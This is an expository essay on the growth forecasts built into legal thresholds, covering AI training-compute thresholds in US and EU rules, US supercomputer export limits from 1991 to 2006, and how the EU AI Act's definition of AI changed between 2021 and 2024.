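# Forecasts of AI Progress Built into Laws and Regulatory Thresholds

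## How a legal threshold contains a forecast

Several governments have tried to identify the AI models that need oversight by setting compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which rules apply. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A threshold has to stay useful for years, while the compute used to train the largest models grows several times over each year. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also predicts, intentionally or not, how fast training compute will grow and what a model trained with a given amount will be able to do once the law applies.

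### What the number counts

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an NVIDIA A100 processor, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in a week, and ten times as many to reach 10^26. Real training runs need more because chips don't sustain their top speed in use.

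Opinions differ on which training steps to count. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of general data. The EU law also counts later work such as fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out, since it usually adds only about 1% to the total compute and developers repeat it many times. They concede that improvements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would.

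Lawmakers took an interest in training compute because of scaling laws. Researchers who trained models of many sizes found that a model's error, which they call loss, falls in a regular way as compute rises, provided that the training data and the number of adjustable values inside the model grow too. A language model with lower loss is better at guessing the next word and tends to be better at other tasks, though those other improvements are less regular. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and scores then jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Scaling laws are also patterns in past data and may not continue to hold. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, a weakness critics have stressed since 2024, but defend it as a first filter. Part of its appeal is that a developer can calculate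 it before training starts, so a law can impose duties before the model exists.

### The first clock: growing training runs

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimated from data up to May 2024 that the training compute of notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For models that ranked among the ten largest at their release, the factor was 5.3 over the whole period and nearer 4.2 after 2018. The institute recommended "4 to 5 times a year" as a summary and as a starting point for predictions. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at the top of that range, at fivefold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Five more years at that pace would multiply training compute by roughly 3,000, the increase that the *International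 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for 2030 if the trend holds.

To see how such a trend becomes a date, suppose that a law sets its threshold at T, that the largest training run so far used C, and that the largest run grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the largest run uses C × g^t. Setting this equal to T and solving for t gives:

t = ln(T/C) / ln(g)

Suppose a parliament sets its threshold at ten times the size of the largest training run so far, on advice that the largest run will grow fourfold each year. Dividing the natural logarithm of 10 (ln 10, or 2.30) by that of 4 (1.39) shows that the first model will reach the threshold after about 1.7 years. If the bill takes a year to pass and another year to come into force, a model will have crossed the threshold before anyone has to comply.

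Raising the threshold tenfold again, to a hundred times the largest run, delays the date it is reached by only another 1.7 years. An error in C has a small effect too, since a parliament that underestimates the largest run by half will be wrong about the date by six months. An error in the growth rate matters more. In the invented case, the wait falls to 1.4 years if the largest run grows 5 times a year, and rises to 3.3 years if it grows 2 times a year.

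Epoch AI's 2024 analysis helps show how well a drafter could have known g. It started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 and trained on about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and projected forward to GPT-4 in March 2023. Growth of 4 times a year gives 10^25 FLOP, and growth of 5 times gives 3 × 10^25. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. But those growth rates draw on data that nobody had in 2020. From earlier models alone, the same analysis finds growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier ones. Carried forward to March 2023, these rates put GPT-4 between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone drafting a law in mid-2020 with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could not have known whether GPT-4 would fall under it.

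The pace of growth in training compute is still uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't compensate with more chips. There are already signs of uneven growth. According to a September 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5. The article forecast that GPT-6 would reverse the drop.

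The RAND Forecasting Initiative has also asked forecasters directly about a threshold crossing, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which covers whether anyone will reach 10^27 operations before June 2027. The question opened in September 2025, when the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. At fivefold annual growth, the formula gives a crossing a little over five months later, in early 2026. But an Epoch AI overview page that includes polling data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Growth may have paused, the page may be out of date, or a developer may have completed a larger run without publishing the figure.

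### The second clock: better methods

While the largest training runs grow, researchers also find ways to get the same results from less compute. This is usually called algorithmic efficiency, though part of the gain comes from better training data. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, it falls tenfold after ln(10)/ln(*a*) years. At 3 times a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 2.1 years. At 6 times a year, this takes about 1.3 years. The legal threshold hasn't changed by then, but a model just under it can do what used to require ten times as much compute.

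*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a 2024 study's estimate that algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches the same figure from the falling price of running models on standard tests, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

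The figure of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and assumed that a model's score equals k × ln(compute) + b, where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures how good the developer's methods are. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each built to one recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result is highly sensitive to k, which was estimated from twelve models. One LLaMA family on its own implies a factor of 4 and another implies 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

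Other estimates vary even more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute used so far to reach each level of capability, then averages the rates across levels with subjective weights to get 60. Anson Ho's February 2026 literature review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found error bars from about 1.1 to 300. His best guess was 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and he warned that his guess might change from day to day.

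Because the growth of training runs and the gain in efficiency follow the same arithmetic, one table serves for both.

| Factor per year | Years until a tenfold change |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 0.6 |

Algorithmic progress may not have a single yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In small models, at around 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations tested made training only about 8 times more efficient. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the switch to an early transformer alone made training 352 times more efficient. If gains do grow with scale, efficiency improves more slowly for small models than for large ones, and a developer working far below a threshold benefits less from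 new methods than the headline rates imply. Ho finds the argument plausible but thinly supported, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions extend about five orders of magnitude further.

Growth in training compute and gains in efficiency compound. Suppose a parliament set its threshold at ten times the compute of the largest existing model because it feared what a model that size could do with the methods of the day. If compute grows 4 times a year and efficiency improves 3 times a year, their combined effect is growth of 12 times a year. A model with the feared capability then arrives in ln(10)/ln(12) years, or about eleven months, using only 36% of the threshold compute. The first model to cross the threshold comes nine months later, so a drafter who forecasts compute growth correctly but ignores efficiency gains will still regulate too late. If efficiency improves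 6 times a year, the feared model arrives in under nine months, at 27% of the threshold.

### Two ways to be wrong

A threshold can cover too many models, so that developers and regulators spend effort on systems that pose little danger, or it can miss dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler call these errors overinclusion and underinclusion. A drafter has to trade one against the other when setting the threshold. A threshold above every existing model covers only the newest and least understood models, and may miss dangerous ones that already exist. A threshold below the frontier leaves a margin of safety but creates paperwork for many developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

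Over time, a fixed threshold tends to produce both errors together. Better methods make the models below it more capable, so it misses more of the models it was meant to catch. The number of models above it also grows as the frontier advances and computing gets cheaper. *Trends in AI* reports that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. At that pace, the cost of a given training run falls to a tenth in just under six years. Heim and Koessler estimated the computing cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024, assuming optimistic rental prices. At $7 million, many more companies could afford one. Smaller developers would then come under rules meant for the largest companies, even though cheaper chips do not make a model of that size any more dangerous. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) concludes that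 regulators will have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise their thresholds.

An official told only to keep the threshold up to date would not know whether to raise or lower it. Rising efficiency is a reason to lower it, while growing numbers of small developers and any evidence that models at the threshold are safe after all are reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall, since society may learn to defend itself against capabilities that were alarming when new.

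### Planning for error

Drafters who expect their number to go wrong have several devices to choose from, and each rests on a smaller forecast.

- A power to update lets a regulator change the number without a new law, on the assumption that officials will act about as fast as the technology moves.
- A relative threshold, set for instance at one tenth of the largest run to date, moves with the frontier and assumes that the danger moves with it.
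- Adding a second condition, such as the developer's revenue or the cost of the training run, spares small developers and assumes that dangerous models will come from rich ones.
- With a broad definition in words, lawmakers leave it to regulators and courts to recognise a dangerous model when one appears.
- An expiry date ends the rule unless the legislature renews it, and so amounts to a guess at how long the rule will remain sensible.
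- Waiting, finally, is a bet that better information will arrive before serious harm does.

Laws often pair a fixed number with a power to update it, as Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act do. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had both, plus a condition that the training compute cost more than $100 million. An update power may also need a timetable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which US federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval to follow.

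Some researchers would rather adjust the unit of compute than the threshold number. A law could refer to 10^25 FLOP "at 2023 levels", much as economists quote prices in the money of a given year, and count a model trained with better methods as if it had used more compute. This would require an agreed measure of efficiency, and none exists, since estimates of efficiency gains range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this approach for now.

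Judging any of these rules as a forecast requires knowing what its drafters predicted, over what period, and what happened. Where they wrote no prediction down, the formula gives an implied one from the threshold, the largest training run at the time, and the growth rate people then expected. A model crossing the threshold doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because the crossing may have been intended. The US order's drafters set the threshold above every model known at the time so that later models would cross it, and the fair test of their forecast is whether the crossing came when they expected and how many models followed. The record of what happened must rest partly on outside estimates, because developers often keep their training compute secret.

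## Export limits on supercomputers, 1990s to 2000s

Compute thresholds for AI have a precedent in US limits on exports of fast computers. The government wanted to keep these computers from countries that might use them to design weapons or break codes, so it required exporters to get a licence for any computer above a set speed. Anyone setting such a limit has to assume that computers above it will stay rare enough to track. But ordinary commercial computers kept reaching the US limit, so the government raised it almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002.

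### From a list of machines to a number

In 1984 the United States and Japan, which made the fastest computers, agreed to coordinate exports of about ten named models. Washington also controlled exports of new machines faster than 100 million floating-point operations a second, but it published no rules, and manufacturers came to see its decisions as arbitrary. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes how a published speed threshold replaced the list. In 1988 the Commerce Department first proposed 160 million operations a second, the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer. In 1991 the two governments settled on 195 million theoretical operations a second (MTOPS).

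Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), a formula that the Western allies' export-control committee adopted in 1990, rates computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It takes the peak rate of each processing element, adjusts it for word length (the number of bits handled in one operation), and combines the results into a single score, with some allowance for how fast data moves inside the machine. For scientific computers, the score is close to millions of floating-point operations per second. Like chip speed, and unlike training compute, it is a rate. An official could calculate it from a description of the hardware without running any software.

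The limit of 195 MTOPS soon applied to machines that nobody had thought of as supercomputers. Makers of workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, became subject to the strictest rules. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company's new products exceeded it. That autumn the administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS, but negotiations with Japan led to a limit of 1,500. *Computers* (1994), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which ran the controls, brought the new limit into force.

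From January 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country, which the government placed in one of four tiers. The disputes that followed were mostly about tier 3, which included China, India and Russia. The table's figures from 1996 onward are for that tier.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Stated reason or basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers' importance to nuclear weapons and missiles |
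| February 1994 | 1,500 | Promoting exports and updating an outdated limit |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Faster machines were becoming too widespread to control |
| July 1999 to February 2000 | Civilian limit up to 20,000 in two steps | For the first step, wide availability |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Rapid advances in microprocessors |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Presidential announcement of 10 January |
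| January 2002 | 190,000 | Faster commercial systems about to reach the market |

The bureau's rules give little detail about how officials chose each figure. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) cites continuing technological advances in the computer industry. The last increase rested on a more specific forecast. According to IT World Canada, the administration told Congress that high-performance computers, mainly systems able to use 32 Intel Itanium processors, would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and that foreign makers would sell such machines if American makers could not.

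The limit rose from 195 in 1991 to 190,000 in 2002, a 974-fold increase in about ten and a half years. It grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, doubling roughly every 13 months. The comparison is imperfect because the 1991 number defined a supercomputer for all destinations, while the 2002 number governed sales to one tier. The civilian limit for tier 3 alone, which was 7,000 in 1996, grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. Both rates are much slower than the four- or fivefold annual growth of AI training compute. But the increases were uneven, and between August 2000 and January 2002 the limit rose nearly fourfold a year.

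The administration said it wanted limits that would remain effective for 18 to 24 months. Machines were improving by a factor of 1.9 a year, so a limit would need to start at about 2.6 to 3.7 times the performance of the computers it was meant to stay ahead of. The August 2000 increase, from 20,000 to 28,000, was a factor of 1.4, and the new limit lasted five months. The next limit lasted a year, and the one after that, 190,000, lasted four years, until the government replaced the performance measure on which the limits were based.

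Some specialists had foreseen this problem. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which did not represent the main panel's views, called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete the same year the United States and Japan agreed on a threshold of 195. It suggested indexing the performance level instead, an early version of a relative threshold. The government kept the fixed number and promised to revise it more often. A notice in the Federal Register (2000) repeated a pledge to review the policy every six months.

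### The Stanford forecasts

To revise a limit, officials needed to know which computers could no longer be controlled and which soon would be uncontrollable. In 1995, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart tried to answer this with a repeatable method. The Commerce Department funded the work and they had about three months to do it. They started from three conditions that any export limit must meet: an important military problem must require a fast computer, a hostile country must be capable of working on that problem, and governments and vendors must be able to control who gets the computer.

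The third condition gives a lower bound, because there is no point in setting the limit below the speed of the best computer a country can build itself or buy from the West without being traced. By 1995 the untraceable Western machines were faster than anything Russia, China or India made. In the paper, a machine's controllability depends on its size, age and price, the number sold, whether dealers handled the sales, and how easily the owner could upgrade it. In 1994 a Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the maximum of eighteen. A buyer could import the small version legally and add processors later without the maker's knowledge, so the paper rates such computers at the speed of their largest configuration.

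They assumed that a new model takes about two years to become uncontrollable, as sales accumulate and a second-hand market develops. This made part of the forecast fairly easy, because the machines that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were already going on sale in 1995. But the two-year lag was a judgement. If machines became uncontrollable after one year, a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would start to go out of date in 1996.

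The first condition sets an upper bound: the limit should be below the computing power that the most important military work needs, or the machines used for that work could be exported freely. The study used data on some 700 US defence applications, and a much smaller number of specialists were asked for the slowest computer that would still do the job. They found this hard to answer because they were used to asking for faster machines. The minimum also tends to fall over time as algorithms improve, though new and more demanding uses appear. The study cites early predictions that the world would need fewer than a dozen computers of the ENIAC's class.

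| Year | Projected speed of the best uncontrollable machine, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 |
| 1996 | 4,800 |
| 1997 | 7,600 |
| Before 2000 | More than 16,000 |

One group of military applications, including processing radar images and developing acoustic sensors, required about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including weather forecasts precise enough for military operations, required about 10,000. On these projections, computers whose export could not be controlled would reach the first level in 1997 and, if growth continued at the same pace, the second about a year later. The authors thought most national security applications were already possible on such machines or would be by the end of the decade. They expected few detailed projections to hold for much more than a year and asked for a review at least annually.

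*Export Controls*, a 1998 report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, describes the study as a key element in the 1996 decision to relax the limits. But the government followed it only in part. The civilian limit of 7,000 was at the top of a range the study's authors considered workable through 1996. The military limit of 2,000 was less than half the speed they said governments could no longer control.

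In May 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration announced that the 1995 forecast had proved correct, since computers above 2,000 MTOPS had become widely available by 1997. This was an easy test, because the study had already put the uncontrollable level at 4,200 MTOPS in 1995. Its projection of more than 16,000 MTOPS by the end of the decade is a better test, and the civilian limit, which reached 20,000 in early 2000, is consistent with it. But the limits are weak evidence of what the market was doing, because officials used the same reasoning to set them.

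The forecast looks less accurate over a longer period. The projected bound rises by about 35% a year. At that pace, 16,000 at the end of 1999 would become about 29,000 by the start of 2002, when the government set its limit at 190,000. The forecast did not extend to 2002, and its 16,000 was a minimum, but the gap shows why the paper recommended annual reviews. A sudden change had already occurred before the paper was written, when workstation makers began putting several processors in one machine and the speed of this class of computer grew a hundredfold in three years.

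Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) applied the method again and found the controls still viable but much weaker than before. Many military applications needed fast computers, but the researchers had trouble finding ones that were extremely important, that a country of concern would realistically pursue, and that would be severely hindered if the country could not get computers above a controllable level of performance.

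### A number in statute

The 1996 policy left exporters to judge whether a buyer was military and therefore whether they needed a licence. In 1997, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, companies sold several high-performance computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China without a licence. Congress responded by tightening the controls in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which became law in November 1997.

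Section 1211 of the act (*50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*, notes) required prior approval for exports of computers above 2,000 MTOPS. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department of planned sales to tier 3 countries so that officials could decide whether to require a licence. The President could change the threshold, but he had to send Congress a justification and wait for it to review the change. The waiting period was 180 days, according to a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2000. If computers sped up at the rate the limits rose over the decade, they would become almost 40% faster in that time.

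By the Stanford projections, the 2,000 MTOPS threshold was already nearly four times too low when Congress adopted it. Goodman and colleagues had noted that a threshold near the lower bound might still serve as a trigger for looking at sales more closely, even if it could not stop determined buyers. Congress wanted that closer look, but it tied the trigger to a number that would go out of date within a few years and then made the number slow to change.

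In July 1999 the administration announced a higher level, but the waiting period delayed it until January 2000. On 31 August Apple released the Power Mac G4, a consumer desktop computer. TechJunkie rates the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS, well over the statutory 2,000. Steve Jobs promoted the machine by telling his audience that the government classed it as a supercomputer and that there were more than 50 countries to which Apple could not export it. Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"* describes a television advertisement in which tanks surround the computer while a narrator calls Pentium PCs harmless.

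Exporters could still sell to tier 3 with government approval, although popular accounts usually call the restriction a ban. These accounts also disagree about the new limit that ended it. TechJunkie reports that the limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS in January 2000, but the official notice dates that figure to August. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* gives 6.5 billion operations a second, or about 6,500 MTOPS, which fits the record better. The Power Mac G4, a consumer product, spent its first four months above a limit that Congress had set less than two years earlier for machines of military concern. Congress later cut the waiting period to 60 days.

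### The auditors' objections

GAO spent years questioning the evidence for each increase. In 1998 it examined whether the evidence in the Stanford study supported the conclusion that machines at these speeds could not be controlled. In testimony, GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and American manufacturers reported no lost sales there to foreign competitors. If so, buyers in those countries had no foreign substitute, and the case for relaxation depended on American machines reaching them through dealers and second-hand markets.

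GAO also found that, except for nuclear weapons, the executive branch had not determined how particular countries might use faster computers, or at what speeds. This question fell under the second Stanford condition, which Goodman and colleagues had largely left to policymakers and intelligence agencies. The Stanford researchers had asked American engineers how much computing American projects needed, and warned that scientists with poorer hardware might manage with less.

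The Stanford authors and the Defense Department both responded to the 1998 findings, and GAO replied to both in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing. The executive branch still justified further increases by arguing that the computers had become so widely available that nobody could control their export. In February 2000 GAO replied that it could not assess whether this was true for the July 1999 increase, because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". This criticism was fair to the government, which had put its numbers into rules without saying what would count as evidence for them, but less fair to the Stanford authors, who had listed the features that make a machine hard to track and conceded that the acceptable cost of control was partly a matter of opinion.

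By August 2002 the limit had risen to 190,000 and the dispute had hardly changed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the President's report had concentrated on the availability of such computers, and called for a more thorough analysis. The 1998 act had required the President to address both their availability and their potential military uses. A forecast of faster machines can show that a limit will soon be hard to enforce, but it doesn't show what a foreign military could do with them.

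### Linked machines and a new measure

By then the measure had a more basic problem than the level of the limit, because a buyer who could not import one machine above it could import many below it and link them together. Goodman and colleagues had described such clusters in 1995. Their owners connected ordinary workstations with commercial networking equipment and coordinated them with free, downloadable software. These parts were all hard to control, so the clusters were too. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* later defined high-performance computers as either single machines or clusters of easily available workstations and personal computers.

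Clusters weakened the controls more for some kinds of work than for others. Networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer in both bandwidth and delay. Clusters therefore did well on problems that divide into independent pieces, such as rendering an image, but badly on weather prediction, where each part of the calculation needs frequent results from the others. The 1995 study estimated that about two-thirds of the weapons research and development programmes it examined could manage with clusters or networks of machines whose export could not be controlled. It still advised against basing the limit on clusters, because a cluster was less useful across the range of applications than a single machine with the same theoretical speed.

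MTOPS could not measure that difference. There was no approved way to calculate the figure for a cluster, and the paper criticised one proposal, which assumed that linked workstations would run at 75% efficiency, as too optimistic for most problems. Even for single machines, the measure left out memory, the speed of connections to other devices, and physical size. A NASA test found that slightly over half of a set of standard programs were too big to run on any of its workstations, whatever their speed. The formula had been a sensible way to sort licence applications quickly when supercomputers were few and similar, but as designs multiplied, two machines with the same score could differ greatly in military value.

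In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, agreed to replace the existing measure of computer performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (formerly the Bureau of Export Administration) adopted the change in April 2006 with *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts floating-point operations per second and weights them by type of processor. The limit became 0.75 weighted teraflops, or 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. According to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers*, the President reported to Congress that APP was easier to calculate and better at separating special-order supercomputers from commercial systems. Later rules for AI chips use a different measure, Total Processing Performance, which applies to the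 individual chip.

APP was a better measure of performance, but adopting it did not settle how to choose the limit. In June 2006 GAO again found that the President's justification did not fully address the requirements of the 1998 act. In December 2009 Wassenaar members agreed to raise the new limit, and the President sent Congress the required report fourteen months later, on 7 February 2011.

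## Defining AI in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

A verbal definition of AI can become outdated even though it contains no numerical threshold for new machines to exceed. Lawmakers who define AI are predicting which features future systems will share, and the law may not cover systems without those features or may be poorly suited to them. The European Union's AI Act ran into this problem before it was finished. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. In between, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rewrote the definition of AI and added a chapter on models the proposal had not covered.

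### A list of techniques and a list of uses

In its summary of the Commission's proposal, the European Parliament described "a single future-proof definition of AI". The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a draft from that November, prints the Commission's wording together with the Council's changes. The Commission defined AI as software that was developed with a technique listed in Annex I and could generate outputs such as content, predictions or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The annex named machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems (programs that apply rules written by specialists), and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The drafters expected techniques to change, so they let the Commission amend the list by delegated act, without a new legislative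 procedure.

A company's duties depended on how risky its system was. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. For some other systems, including chatbots, companies only had to disclose the use of AI, and for most systems they had no new duties. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine or a lift, or if its provider intended it for a use listed in Annex III. These uses included filtering job applications, judging creditworthiness and deciding who gets into a school. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, set the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

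Regulating AI by its intended purpose works well for a product that only screens CVs, because the provider knows what the product is for and can test it on job applications before selling it. But a system that also translates contracts and answers medical questions has no single purpose to test it against. The drafters had in effect predicted that the maker of every AI system would choose its purpose in advance. That was already doubtful in April 2021, because eleven months earlier OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could attempt many different language tasks.

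### Adding general-purpose AI

The Council's November 2021 draft tried to deal with the problem by exempting general-purpose AI, which it described as able to perform "generally applicable functions" such as translation, speech recognition and question answering. The draft treated these systems as having no intended purpose under the law, so selling them would trigger no duties. A company that put one to a high-risk use would become its provider, with the obligations that entailed. Each regulated system would still have a purpose, but a company further down the supply chain would choose it. That company might not know how the original developer had trained the system, and the draft called for the developer to cooperate only "as appropriate".

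The Council changed its mind during 2022. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records that the Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December, with a new title on general-purpose AI systems. Those that might end up in high-risk uses would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. This postponed the hardest part, which was deciding what developers should do. A provider could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position, so the Council had begun to regulate general-purpose AI before most of the public had used it.

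Parliament had more time to react, and its position of June 2023 put duties directly on developers of foundation models, which it described as models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. These developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and register their models, however customers used them. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used.

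In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. The Act, as quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. Developers must document these models and give information to companies that build on them. They have further duties for models with systemic risk, which the law presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

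Under the Act, a model is a component of an AI system, which also needs something like a user interface. Lawmakers added the new chapter to govern models but kept the 2021 risk classes for systems. They also kept the assumption behind those classes, so a system's class still depends largely on its intended purpose.

### From techniques to behaviour

Governments worried that the 2021 definition's list of techniques covered too much, since "statistical approaches" could include a lot of ordinary software. The Council first required that a system work out how to reach its objectives through "learning, reasoning or modelling". By December 2022 it had narrowed the techniques to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, according to *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023). According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the aim was to separate AI from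 simpler software. ChatGPT wasn't the reason lawmakers gave up the list, because the 2021 definition already covered it as software developed with machine learning that generated content.

Parliament dropped the annex and moved towards the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's 2019 definition, like the Commission's proposal, referred to human-defined objectives. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the final Act closely follows the new version.

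| | Proposal, April 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of thing | "software" | "machine-based system" |
| Test for being AI | Developers used a technique in Annex I | The system "infers" how to generate outputs |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Autonomy | Only in the preamble | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | Absent | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
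| Who can amend it | The Commission, for the list of techniques | Parliament and the Council |

Removing "human-defined" from the definition corrected a prediction about how people would build AI. Developers often don't write down every goal that a machine-learning system ends up pursuing. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that implicit objectives may come from the training data or the system's interaction with its environment.

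The words about autonomy and adaptiveness exclude very few systems. The Commission requires some autonomy but sets a low bar. A system that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it produces the output without the person controlling or exactly specifying it. Adaptiveness means that a system can keep learning in use, and the word "may" makes it optional. The OECD's text says in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in both respects. The EU moved the two terms into the main definition, where a reader could think both are required. In practice, the definition relies on the verb "infers" to separate AI from other software, and the Commission calls the capability to infer indispensable.

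### The price of flexibility

This style of drafting is called technology-neutral. The law describes what a system does rather than how it works, so that it will still apply when engineers find new methods. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that lawmakers chose a functional definition to avoid updating it continually. The definition could go a long time without an update, since the Commission reads "machine-based" as including quantum computers and even biological systems that can compute.

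The drawback is that companies find it harder to tell whether the law applies to them. Under the Act's preamble, the definition should be clear but also provide "the flexibility to accommodate the rapid technological developments in this field", and these aims conflict. The Commission's guidelines explain each of the definition's seven elements but conclude that no exhaustive list of the systems it covers or excludes is possible. The guidelines also aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

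The examples in the guidelines are difficult to reconcile. The Commission counts searching among the operations that allow a system to infer, but excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a fixed rule. It gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, then refers a few pages later to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". For some optimisation software, it treats long-established use as a sign that the system does only basic data processing, although a technique's age is weak evidence of what it can do. The 2021 annex would have given the maker of the chess program a clearer answer, because it listed search methods.

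In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses describes the problems that new technology creates for law: new activities may need their own rules, it may be unclear how existing rules apply, and existing rules may cover too much or too little, or become obsolete. The AI Act ran into most of these problems before its main duties took effect. General-purpose models needed new rules, the first definition of AI was too broad, and the final one left software makers unsure how it applied.

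Roger Brownsword, in *Rights, Regulation, and the Technological Revolution* (2008), describes how law becomes disconnected from technology. Sometimes the law's wording no longer describes what exists. In other cases the wording still fits, but the technology raises a question about values that lawmakers never settled. British law on embryo research is an example of both. The 1990 statute defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and scientists later found a way to create embryos by cloning instead. In 2003 the country's highest court held that the statute covered cloned embryos anyway. The decision settled what the wording covered, but whether to allow cloning for research was a separate moral question.

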